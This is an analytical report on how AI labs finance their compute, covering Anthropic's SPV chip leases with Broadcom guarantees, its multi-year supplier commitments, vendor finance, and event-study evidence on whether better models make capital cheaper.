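Anthropic spends billions of dollars on compute but buys very little equipment. Other companies buy most of the chips and construct the buildings, often with borrowed money. Lenders provide that money because Anthropic has signed contracts to pay for the capacity over many years. A lab can get far more computing capacity this way than it could buy outright, but it must make most of the payments whether or not its sales grow.

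### How a lab uses other companies' borrowing

In the simpler arrangement, a cloud company such as Amazon or Oracle uses its own profits or loans to build a data centre and sells the computing time to a lab. Its lenders assess the whole cloud business, so the lab's finances are only part of the risk.

In the other arrangement, financiers set up a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own one set of assets. The vehicle borrows money, buys chips, leases them to the lab and uses the rent to repay its lenders. If the lab stops paying, the lenders can claim only the vehicle's chips and contracts, so they must judge how likely the lab is to keep paying and how much used chips would sell for.

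Labs like these deals because borrowing usually costs less than selling shares. Investors in Anthropic's shares probably require a return of 12% a year or more, while most of the lenders in the deal below accepted less than 6%, and lenders don't receive a share of the company. The vehicle's loans also stay off the lab's accounts. The lease does appear there, because US rules require a tenant to record the present value of its future rent as a liability, as Cape Fear Advisors explained in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*.

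### The $35 billion chip lease

In June 2026, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone completed a financing deal for Google's AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), that Anthropic would lease. Early press reports put the deal at about $36 billion. Apollo (2026) confirmed $35 billion and said the money would help provide more than one gigawatt of computing capacity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

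Apollo did not publish the terms. They come from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg and the Financial Times, whose reports 董, in *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, and The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 bln Anthropic chip deal* summarise. A unit of Apollo put in $800 million and became the vehicle's owner. The vehicle borrowed the rest in three layers:

| Layer | Amount | Interest rate | Lenders | Broadcom's guarantee |
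|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 notes | $6 billion | US Treasury yield plus 1 percentage point | Banks | Yes |
| A2 notes | $24 billion | 5.75% | Insurers and other institutions | Yes |
| B notes | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Investors willing to take more risk | No |

Broadcom, which produces the chips with Google, guaranteed the A1 and A2 notes. If Anthropic misses its rent for a set period, the vehicle sells the chips and repays the holders of those notes first. Broadcom covers whatever they are still owed.

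Suppose Anthropic stopped paying when the vehicle owed $20 billion on the A notes and $4 billion on the B notes. If the chips sold for $12 billion, the A lenders would get that money plus $8 billion from Broadcom, and the B lenders and Apollo's unit would get nothing. If the chips sold for $22 billion, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B lenders would recover half of what they were owed.

Broadcom disclosed in its quarterly report that it could have to pay at most $29 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. It could recover some of its costs by taking over the lease or selling the equipment. The amount would depend on the price of used chips, which no filing estimates. Lenders disagree about how fast AI chips lose value, and TPUs may be harder to place than Nvidia's chips because fewer companies have software that runs on them.

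The guarantee made the loan much cheaper. The A2 lenders accepted 5.75% because they relied mainly on Broadcom's credit, while the B lenders, who relied on Anthropic's, wanted 8.5%. At 8.5%, the A2 notes would cost the vehicle another $660 million a year. That figure overstates the guarantee's value a little, because the B lenders also wanted compensation for being repaid last. Meta gave similar support to the vehicle that owns its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, whose bonds then traded much like Meta's own, according to 董.

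If Treasuries yield a little over 4%, the average interest rate on the three layers is about 6%. Repaying $34.5 billion at that rate in five equal yearly payments would cost about $8.2 billion a year, or 10% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in October. The actual rent may be lower if the lenders expect to recover part of their money by selling the chips at the end.

### What lenders wanted by October

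On 26 October, the day Anthropic published its prospectus, Blackstone and three banks announced a second, larger deal. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes the same basic structure as the first. A new vehicle will buy chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic from 2027, with a Broadcom guarantee on its senior debt.

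Two unnamed people told Reuters that the senior debt was about $43.5 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). That leaves about $19.5 billion without a guarantee, up from $5.3 billion in June. Investors were therefore willing to take nearly four times as much of Anthropic's own risk, though the interest rate they asked for is not public.

Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spent almost two months asking banks to lend, and some became uneasy in the final weeks, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in ServerNews' *Broadcom договорилась с банками о кредитах на $63 млрд*. The banks agreed after Tan offered higher interest rates and further assurances about the guarantee. Guaranteed loans for Anthropic's chips therefore probably became more expensive in the second half of 2026, even as Anthropic's revenue grew. A general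 rise in bond yields may explain part of the increase.

The banks had reason to worry about Broadcom as well as Anthropic. Broadcom's maximum payment under the October guarantee is about $43 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which summarises a Fortune report. With June's $29 billion, the total is about $72 billion. The credit rating agency Moody's called Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that its risk would rise if it did several such deals in a short time. Broadcom intends to do more through its financing platform with Apollo and Blackstone, which is meant to pay for over 20 gigawatts of capacity by 2028 for labs including OpenAI (Quartz, 2026).

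Under a March 2026 agreement, Anthropic can also pay some of its quarterly rent by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes at 9% interest. If Anthropic misses revenue targets, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, receiving about $11.8 billion of shares for every $10 billion it is owed. If Anthropic issued all the notes and then defaulted, Broadcom could lose money on both the notes and the guarantees.

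### Who bears the losses

In the June deal, losses would fall first on Apollo's $800 million, then on the B notes, and then on Broadcom under its guarantee. Banks and insurers would lose money on the A notes only if Broadcom failed to pay or the shortfall exceeded the guarantee's $29 billion limit. The buyers of the A2 notes include Athene, Apollo's insurance company, according to Communications Today. Athene invests the money that will later pay its customers' pensions and policies.

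Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, said that supplier guarantees may make each loan safer while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. One company's failure to pay could hurt Broadcom, its lenders and its shareholders at the same time. Someone who owns Broadcom shares, Blackstone funds and a life insurance policy may unknowingly depend on Anthropic's rent payments in three ways.

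Central banks raised a similar concern before either deal closed. The Bank of England said in December 2025 that outside finance, mostly debt, would pay for about half of the AI infrastructure planned over the following five years, and warned that losses on those loans could threaten financial stability if asset prices fell. In January 2026, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, noted that private lenders charged AI companies about as much as other borrowers, even though stock investors expected exceptional growth from them. The economists argued that either the lenders were underestimating the risk or the shareholders were overestimating the profits. The higher rates that banks obtained in October suggest that some lenders have since become more cautious.

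### Anthropic's commitments by supplier

Leases for Broadcom's equipment make up only part of what Anthropic has promised to pay. Tom's Hardware listed the main contracts in the October prospectus:

| Supplier | Amount | Ends | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (TPU leases) | About $161.2 billion, excluding interest | Five years after each lease starts | Only if Broadcom defaults |
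| SpaceX (Nvidia chips) | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google (TPUs) | At least $114.5 billion | 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | Only after a breach or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale (Nvidia chips) | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
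| Lambda (Nvidia chips) | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Partly, if Lambda cannot secure a building in time |

These seven contracts total $637 billion. Two more have no fixed price. Anthropic expects to pay AMD over $20 billion for chips, and to spend $125 to $150 billion on further TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031.

The SpaceX contract has grown fastest. The monthly payment was $1.25 billion under the agreements signed in May, and it will be about $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers the full capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. At that rate, Anthropic will pay SpaceX $37 billion a year, almost as much as its annualized third-quarter spending on all compute. The SpaceX contract is also the easiest large contract for Anthropic to cancel, but SpaceX has the same right. Because SpaceX owns xAI, it could take the capacity back to train a competing model.

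Anthropic is also starting to take on work it used to leave to cloud companies. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it leases or buys the chips for a site, while partners provide the land, power and operations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. This should make Anthropic less dependent on cloud companies that sell rival models. But Tully reported that chips and other equipment are around 80% of a data centre's cost, so the plan will require much more capital from Anthropic or its lenders.

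### Why the published totals differ

Press reports have given at least six totals for Anthropic's commitments, mostly because reporters counted different things. New contracts also contributed. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* describes two of the early estimates, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the latest company figure.

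| Total | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | Reuters, via IBTimes UK | Expected spending over ten years in a draft prospectus; about 80% payable regardless of use |
| Over $500 billion | Daily Sabah | Contracts with six partners |
| $542–567 billion | Fortune, via UA.News | $417 billion of signed agreements plus the future TPU capacity |
| $630–637 billion | Tully; Kahawatungu | The seven priced contracts above |
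| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware; MarketWatch has the top figure | The same seven, AMD and the future TPU capacity |
| $900.9 billion | Amended prospectus, 10 November | All of Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, to 2045 |

The best figure for what Anthropic owes is $900.9 billion, because it is the company's own total. Three days before the shares were priced, many investors would still have known the $895.4 billion figure from an earlier amendment, which counts the same things. Neither total includes deals without a fixed price, which Mint estimates at another $150 to $175 billion.

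About $264 billion of Anthropic's total comes from outside the seven priced contracts. The prospectus mentions other agreements without describing them, and Anthropic's suppliers have disclosed some of these. One is a 20-year lease on a data centre in Kentucky, worth about $19 billion to the site's owner, TeraWulf. All seven priced contracts appear to end by 2036, so the payments due from 2037 to 2045 are probably for long leases like this one.

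### What Anthropic owes by 2030

Anthropic's total covers almost twenty years, so it says little about the next few years until it is divided by due date. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, which gives this schedule:

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
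| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic's October run rate of $81 billion is most of the revenue it needs to cover the first year's payments, but the larger payments after that will be harder to cover. Costs other than compute took about 34% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, excluding the one-off donation charge. At that share, Anthropic would need about $177 billion of yearly revenue, or 2.2 times October's pace, to cover the average payment in the second period. Sales would have to grow around 35% a year to reach that level by the middle of the period, and they grew by more than that in the third quarter alone.

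If sales stayed at October's level, Anthropic would have about $53 billion a year left for compute. That would fall short of its commitments by $17 billion in the first year and about $64 billion a year after that, or roughly $225 billion in total by the end of 2030. Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and unused bank credit at the end of September, and raised $117.6 billion in November. Together these would just cover the shortfall. With the money from the listing, Anthropic could therefore withstand several years of flat sales, provided that it bought no compute beyond its commitments and margins held up. The money would not be enough if sales fell sharply.

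### OpenAI's plans

OpenAI has filed its prospectus confidentially, so outsiders have no similar schedule of its payments. Its public totals have also changed. In November 2025, Altman said OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, a figure that included both provisional agreements and firm contracts. By February 2026, according to CNBC, the company was telling investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030.

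OpenAI plans to spend $600 billion on compute from 2026 to 2030, an average of $120 billion a year, which is 2.4 times its annualised revenue of $50 billion. Anthropic's commitments to the end of 2030 average $106 billion a year, 1.3 times its October run rate. The comparison makes OpenAI look somewhat worse than it is, because its figure covers all the compute it plans to buy, some of which it may be able to cancel, while Anthropic will buy more than it has already contracted for. OpenAI also leaves some partner sales out of its revenue, and counting them would lower its ratio to about 1.7.

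OpenAI still depends more on growth than Anthropic does, because its sales leave no surplus for larger bills. Its suppliers have borrowed heavily on the assumption that it will pay. *Apollo Muscles In on Wall Street’s Turf With $300 Billion of Loans* (Benitez, 2026) lists a $38 billion loan for Oracle data centre projects in Texas and Wisconsin, two states where Oracle is developing capacity for OpenAI.

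### When suppliers buy shares in their customers

Some suppliers also finance the labs that buy from them. Daily Sabah reported that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, and that Google has committed up to $40 billion. Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have also bought Anthropic shares, and Amazon and Nvidia are large investors in OpenAI. Large cloud companies had previously committed $15 billion of the $65 billion in Anthropic's May round, according to GIC, a Singaporean state investor.

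Suppose Amazon pays $1 for new Anthropic shares. Anthropic spends the dollar on Amazon's cloud service, so Amazon gets its cash back and books $1 of revenue. If providing the service costs Amazon 65 cents, it also books 35 cents of profit. In effect, it has paid 65 cents for $1 of shares. If investors later value Anthropic 50% more highly, Amazon can book another 50 cents as a gain on the shares. Amazon can report the revenue, the profit and the gain before any outside customer has paid anything.

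Critics argue that such deals inflate apparent demand. Investors may treat the $1 of cloud revenue as evidence that customers want AI and bid up Amazon's shares, which would make it easier for Amazon to finance more data centres and investments in labs. Long contracts have a similar effect. Google reported $462.3 billion of cloud sales under contract but not yet delivered, and if that total includes all of Anthropic's $114.5 billion minimum, Anthropic accounts for about a quarter of it. Google also owns about 14% of Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

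Supporters call this ordinary vendor finance. Car makers lend to car buyers, and Nvidia helps finance some of its large customers, so Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thinks Broadcom has to do the same to compete. A supplier may also judge a lab better than a bank can, since it sees how much computing the lab uses. The chips are also used to serve paying customers.

Supplier money has made Anthropic's purchases easier but doesn't account for most of them. Even if Amazon invests the full $33 billion, that will pay for only 30% of the $110 billion that Anthropic must spend with Amazon. Google's $40 billion is 35% of its minimum contract. Anthropic has to find the rest elsewhere, and its customers paid $17.0 billion in the third quarter, well above its compute bill of about $9.8 billion. The critics have a better case against OpenAI, which could not pay its current bills without investors.

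Vendor finance can be risky even when demand is real. Telecom equipment makers such as Lucent lent heavily to their customers in the late 1990s, and when many of those customers failed, the makers lost both the loans and future orders. If a lab ran into trouble, a cloud company that owned shares in it would likewise see its investment lose value just as the lab bought less from it.

### Why fixed payments depend on future sales

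Suppose a lab has $100 billion of revenue, $60 billion of compute costs and $40 billion of other costs. Its revenue equals its costs, so its revenue coverage is 100%. It then signs a contract that will raise its compute bill to $120 billion in two years. If its other costs don't change, it will need $160 billion of revenue to break even. This year's accounts don't show whether it will have that much. If sales stay at $100 billion, it will then be $60 billion short each year.

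A lab that signed only for compute its current sales could pay for would avoid the problem, but it would run out of capacity while demand was growing, because suppliers need time to obtain chips and power. EconoTimes reported that Amodei described this trade-off in December 2025. If Anthropic buys too little compute, customers go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may not earn enough to pay for it. He said Anthropic plans for a low-growth outcome near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, which it expects sales to exceed about nine times in ten.

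That rule is only as reliable as the forecasts behind it. Labs' past revenue forecasts for investors were mostly too low, which would have made the rule safer than it sounds, but OpenAI's 2026 targets were too high. A forecaster who has seen only rapid growth may also underestimate how bad the worst tenth of outcomes could be. Broadcom disclosed in April that Anthropic's use of the capacity depends on its "continued commercial success", so Anthropic's suppliers are relying on the same forecast.

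A lab can keep some flexibility by paying more for shorter contracts or by choosing suppliers that allow it to cancel, as Anthropic has done with SpaceX. But according to Tully, about 70% of the value of Anthropic's seven priced contracts is non-cancellable. Anthropic has to pay that part from future sales, reserves or new money from investors.

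## Whether money gets cheaper when models improve

Labs have promised to pay for compute with revenue they have not yet earned, and investors and lenders set the cost of financing the gap. If a better model lowers that cost, it helps fund further progress. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues gathered the evidence on feedback loops in AI development and listed no measurement of this effect. Among the data they wanted were credible estimates of how labs' financing costs, through shares or debt, respond to changes in capabilities.

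They want to know how much a better model increases investor funding because they treat a lab's budget as growing with the quality of its models. A better model can raise the budget through sales or fundraising. Outsiders can roughly observe the sales, but nobody knows the effect on fundraising. Not knowing this matters most for OpenAI, whose customers pay for only about half of its operations.

Money gets cheaper for a lab when lenders accept a lower interest rate or when investors accept a smaller share of the company for each dollar. By the second measure, Anthropic's money became about 25 times cheaper between March 2025 and November 2026, as the stake it gave up for each $1 billion raised fell from 1.6% to 0.07%. But its annualised revenue grew 81-fold over the same period, which is more than enough to explain the change. It is still unknown whether investors would pay more for a lab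 with better models and the same sales.

A good estimate might find, to use invented figures, that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score combining many benchmarks, raises a lab's valuation by 2% at unchanged revenue and lowers its interest rate by 0.05 percentage points. If the 2% were right, a model one point better would have let Anthropic raise about $2.4 billion more for the same share of the company in November, when its listing and private placement together raised $117.6 billion. The estimate would need an error range and would have to be based on improvements that cheap money had not funded. It would also need a separate figure for the effect of a rival's improvement, which could have the opposite sign.

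### How an event study works

Economists usually measure how investors react to news with an event study. They take the change in a price around the news and subtract the change they would have expected anyway:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's average daily drift and β is the percentage it usually moves when the market moves 1%. Both come from a period before the event.

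Suppose a chip maker is worth $2 trillion, with α near zero and β of 1.5. On the day a lab releases a model, the market falls 1% and the chip maker falls 6%. The market's fall accounts for 1.5 points, so the abnormal return is −4.5%, a loss of $90 billion in market value. If abnormal returns on ordinary days have a standard deviation of 2%, a move this large happens by chance on about two days in a hundred.

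Other news on the same day can distort the result for a single event, so researchers average over many. With 30 independent releases, 2% daily noise shrinks to 2 ÷ √30, or about 0.4%, in the average, which makes a small average effect detectable. The average is reliable only if nothing else regularly moves prices on release dates.

### Interest rates across the economy

Most of the research concerns government bonds, whose yields set a floor on companies' borrowing costs. In theory, AI progress should raise these yields. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that people have less reason to save today if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill everyone, so borrowers must offer them more. In the simplest version, the real interest rate equals people's impatience plus a constant, often taken to be around one, times their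 expected consumption growth. With a constant of one, an increase in expected growth from 2% to 5% a year would raise real rates by three percentage points.

An increase of that size would raise the required return that Rolfes used for Anthropic from 12% to 15%. With long-run growth held at Rolfes's 3%, the same cash flows would be worth a quarter less. The loss disappears if the lab's long-run growth also rises by three points, so higher rates would most hurt the labs that investors expect to miss the boom.

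Chow and colleagues observed in a post that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth can take different forms. For example, if AI mostly brings new products that nobody can buy yet, people may still want to save for them.

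In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) find that long-term US Treasury yields fell around major AI model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. These results come from the July 2026 version, which adds up the daily changes in yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after it.

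To see how often chance would produce such a fall, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year, and repeated the calculation. With a shorter window of 15 trading days either side, and after a correction for testing many bonds at once, random dates would produce a result as extreme about 4% of the time (p = 0.039). With the 30-day window the figure was 13%, which is too high to rule out chance.

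Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier after 17 releases and later after 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases followed by earlier forecasts. Yields on the bonds of financially strong companies followed the same pattern.

The same paper contains the closest published result to the one Cunningham and colleagues asked for. Credit spreads, the extra interest companies pay to borrow compared with the government, widened by a statistically significant amount around the 13 disappointing releases. They narrowed slightly around the others, but that could be chance. Companies in general therefore seem to have paid somewhat more to borrow when AI progress disappointed. But the bond indices cover large, established companies, and labs' lenders may react very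 differently. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares hardly moved around either group of releases.

Even if the fall in yields is real, it saves a lab little on its loans. A rate 0.1 points lower would save $43.5 million a year on the $43.5 billion of senior debt in Anthropic's October chip deal, about a thousandth of the company's annualized third-quarter compute spending. By comparison, Broadcom's guarantee on the June deal was worth up to 2.75 points. The effect on shares could be larger. If shareholders' required return fell from 12% to 11.9%, the same cash flows would be worth about 1.1% more, or $17 billion at Anthropic's offer price.

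The reason yields fell is still disputed. Under a standard model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or else lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 points. It would be strange for good news about AI to make investors expect less growth. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and a co-author, proposes instead that yields fall because investors expect more growth. In this account, faster growth makes government debt safer because it raises tax revenue far more than spending. The paper cites an official US budget rule of thumb in which growth 0.1 points slower for a decade reduces revenue by $572 billion and mandatory spending by $43 billion.

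The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Björkegren calculated that the estimates in an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper imply that model releases in 2023 and 2024 together lowered Treasury yields by 1.5 percentage points, at a time when those yields averaged about 4.25%.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) also widened the sample to 47 releases. Of these, 24 were closed models, which customers can use only through the lab, and 23 were open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Yields on 30-year Treasuries fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around the closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around the open ones, so the average effect across all 47 was almost zero. The paper found no such split by a model's test scores, its distance from the best model of the day or its developer's country. If bond investors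 were responding to the prospect of more capable AI in general, both kinds of release should have moved yields in the same direction. The evidence therefore does not support the claim that AI progress as such lowers interest rates.

### Shares and a rival's new model

Share prices might show the effect more directly, but neither of the two leading independent labs had shares on an exchange until Anthropic's listing, so researchers have had to use other companies. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) measured how closely each company's shares followed the growth of AI use on OpenRouter, the model marketplace. Over five days around releases by frontier labs, shares in the most exposed companies beat those in the least exposed by 1.7%. Controlling for company size, recent price trends and other known influences reduced the difference to 0.9%,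 with weak statistical support. Releases by other developers had smaller effects.

Their main result is that from January 2024 to April 2026, the companies most exposed to AI returned 0.604 percentage points a week more than the least exposed, or about 37% a year if compounded. If investors demanded those returns as compensation for risk, exposure to AI made capital more expensive for these companies, contrary to the idea that progress makes money cheaper. The economists also offer a simpler explanation, that investors kept discovering AI would benefit these companies more than they had thought. Little more than two years of returns, during a period of rapid change, is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

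Two Chinese releases show more clearly how progress elsewhere can hurt a lab. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025 at about one twenty-seventh of the per-token price of OpenAI's comparable model. It also claimed very low training costs, which analysts later questioned. Nvidia lost roughly $590 billion of market value a week later, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), by which time DeepSeek's app had passed ChatGPT on Apple's US store. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at about half the per-token price of OpenAI's strongest one.

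Taboga (2026) compared the two episodes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* and published the raw price changes. The adjusted columns below subtract the change in world share prices, which is a cruder correction than a proper event study because it assumes that β is 1 for every company. The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where traders bet on the value of companies that have not yet listed.

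| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Adjusted | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World shares | −0.9% | – | −1.7% | – |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −16.1 | −4.6% | −2.9 |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −3.3 | −6.5% | −4.8 |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −1.2 | −0.5% | +1.2 |
| Anthropic futures | – | – | −1.8% | −0.1 |
| OpenAI futures | – | – | −5.0% | −3.3 |
| MiniMax | – | – | −17.1% | −15.4 |
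| Zhipu | – | – | −35.1% | −33.4 |

Investors treated DeepSeek's model as news that AI would need fewer chips. Shares in Meta and Amazon, which buy many chips, rose slightly over the same days. The reaction looks mistaken in hindsight, since Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion to $82 billion over the following year as cheaper models led people to use far more of them. DeepSeek's model didn't obviously frighten the labs' own investors either. Two months later Anthropic raised $3.5 billion and OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round, though nobody can know what terms they would have got without DeepSeek.

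Kimi K3 hurt other sellers of similar models. Before its release, Zhipu had the highest-scoring open-weight model. After a 35.1% fall in its share price, a company has to issue 54% more shares to raise the same amount. Chinese technology groups with other businesses, such as Alibaba and Tencent, lost little. Taboga argues that customers buy a whole service, including software, computing capacity and legal guarantees, and that companies that own those other parts lose less when a competitor matches their model.

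Within days of the release, Moonshot was reportedly seeking a listing at about $30 billion. Its annualised revenue in June was $300 million, so the valuation was about 100 times revenue, compared with 19 times for Anthropic in November. The multiple also reflects Moonshot's small size and fast growth, but the case fits the idea that a strong model attracts investment before it brings in revenue. Taboga adds that Moonshot temporarily had to stop taking new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them.

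A single release seems to have lowered the cost of capital for its developer and raised it for its closest rivals. An average across all labs could therefore show no effect, even if each lab's financing depended strongly on how its models compared with the others'.

Taboga warns against reading his figures as causal. Both periods fell in earnings season, and in July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip makers while the war between the United States and Iran escalated again. The results also depend on the comparison used. Anthropic's futures gained 2.6 points relative to world technology shares, which fell 4.4% during the Kimi K3 episode, while OpenAI's lost only 0.6. The futures markets are also thinly traded, so a few traders can move the price.

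### OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026

OpenAI's latest fundraising is the closest thing to a test of whether a strong model helps a lab raise money on better terms. According to Reuters' sources, cited by The Paypers, OpenAI told investors after releasing GPT-6 Astra in September that growth had accelerated and that annualised revenue would rise from $50 billion to $70 billion by the end of the year. Yet investors paid about 30% less for each dollar of its sales than in March, and OpenAI cut both the price and the size of the round while it still had the same leading model.

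Investors had already supplied OpenAI with $15 billion when the disappointing GPT-6.2 came out on 17 November, so the price of that round does not reflect the release. Any effect will appear in the terms of OpenAI's next fundraising, mixed with the effects of the autumn's flat sales.

Estimates of Anthropic's value before its listing changed greatly for reasons other than models. Prospective buyers put it at up to $2 trillion in early October, then at $1.4 to $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances. After the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4% on 5 November, they lowered it to between $1.2 and $1.3 trillion, more than a third below the $2 trillion estimate. Anthropic nonetheless priced its shares at $83, above its original range, the day after GPT-6.2 came out. Most investors had probably placed their orders by then, so the price is weak evidence of how they judged the rival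 model.

Anthropic's shares have traded for only two weeks, since 19 November, and their first day was unusual. That is too little data for an event study, which needs a long run of ordinary days to establish how a share normally moves with the market.

The little evidence on debt suggests that borrowing gets more expensive as models improve. Banks held out for higher interest on Anthropic's October chip deal, though a general rise in bond yields may partly explain this.

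### Other ways progress could raise the cost of money

Lenders who rely on chips as security face a risk that shareholders may not. If a lab finds a way to do the same work with half the computing and customers do not respond by using more, used chips lose value, and the holders of unguaranteed notes recover less after a default. They would want a higher rate even if that lab became more profitable. The investors who sold Nvidia in January 2025 were worried about the same kind of progress. So far, growth in demand for computing has kept it from lowering chip prices.

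More capable models could also bring regulation or frighten investors directly. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight, The Paypers reported. If investors come to think there is an extra 1% chance each year that a government halts the business or an accident destroys it, they will discount its cash flows as if the required return had risen by about one percentage point. Under Rolfes's assumptions, that lowers Anthropic's value by 10%. Government bond prices do not show this fear growing. If the standard model is right and Treasury yields fell because investors changed their minds about extreme outcomes, investors came to think those outcomes less likely. But a ban on selling the most capable models would hurt labs without affecting government debt, so bond yields don't measure how much investors worry about one.

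### Why the existing evidence cannot settle it

Investors usually know that a model is coming, so its release changes a lab's valuation only to the extent that it surprises them. Suppose a lab would be worth $1,050 billion with a strong new model and $950 billion with a weak one, and investors put the chance of a strong one at 80%. The lab is then worth $1,030 billion before the release. A strong model would add $20 billion and a weak one would remove $80 billion, although the difference between the two outcomes is $100 billion. A study of only successful releases would therefore measure a fifth of that difference.

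Early access to models makes the timing of the effect even harder to identify. Andrews and Farboodi note that an outside testing group received OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did, and in their data yields start to move 10 to 15 trading days before a release. DeepSeek's effect came a week after its release. A short window misses these movements, but a long one includes other news and overlaps with other releases, since the four labs had sixteen release dates in 2025 alone.

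Comparing labs over years instead of days has a different problem, because money and compute produce both better models and higher revenue. If interest rates fall and a lab raises $10 billion on good terms, it could buy chips and, a year later, have a better model, more capacity to serve customers and a higher valuation. Anyone who plotted valuation against capability might conclude that the better model attracted the money, even though the lab raised the money first and used it to build the model.

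Anthropic's and OpenAI's main rounds since March 2025 provide only seven changes in valuation from one round to the next. Revenue and capability both rose in every interval, so these data cannot separate their effects on valuation. Labs also choose when to raise money. OpenAI hurried to secure commitments before Anthropic's listing, according to The Paypers, and a company that can wait will tend to sell shares when investors are enthusiastic. The recorded prices therefore leave out the terms that labs would have got in bad months.

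Investors may also care about a model only because of the sales it brings. Oracle's and CoreWeave's shares fell further after the October report that OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion, not $70 billion, though OpenAI's models had not changed. In the DeepSeek episode, news about a model moved prices far more, before anyone had revenue figures. Investors evidently respond to both model news and sales, but nobody has measured how much a lab's own funding depends on each. If investors react mainly to sales, a lab whose models improve while its revenue stalls, as OpenAI's did in the autumn, will find money harder to raise.

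### Data that would settle it

Within a few years, Anthropic's share price will be the best source of evidence on whether better models make capital cheaper, along with OpenAI's if it lists in 2027. Researchers would need a forecast of each model's benchmark scores from just before its release, perhaps from a prediction market. They could then compare the share's abnormal return with the gap between the actual and forecast scores, which accounts for improvements investors already expected. They would need to leave out releases that coincide with financial results.

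Even then, researchers could at first detect only fairly large effects. If Anthropic's shares have a daily abnormal movement of around 3%, a plausible figure for a young and volatile stock, the noise over a three-day window is about 5.2%. Averaging over ten releases reduces it to 1.6%, so researchers could reliably detect an average effect of about 3.3%, or $50 billion at the offer price. Detecting a 1% effect would take more than a hundred releases.

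Loans would show how better models affect the cost of borrowing. In Anthropic's June chip deal, the extra interest on the notes without Broadcom's guarantee depends mostly on what lenders think of Anthropic and what they expect the chips to sell for. If those notes trade and their prices are published, the prices before and after each model release would be close to what Cunningham and colleagues requested. A series of loans made at different dates, with the same security and guarantor, would be nearly as useful.

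Labs could produce stronger evidence themselves. A lab could choose a release day at random within a two-week period, so that it could not pick a favourable moment. Before a funding round, it could ask investors for bids, show them an unreleased model and ask again. Its revenue would be the same both times, so the change in bids would measure what the model alone was worth to them. Labs already hold some of the necessary records, including investors' bids at different prices in past rounds, but they have a commercial reason to keep them private.

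## A model of the loop from capabilities to expectations to compute

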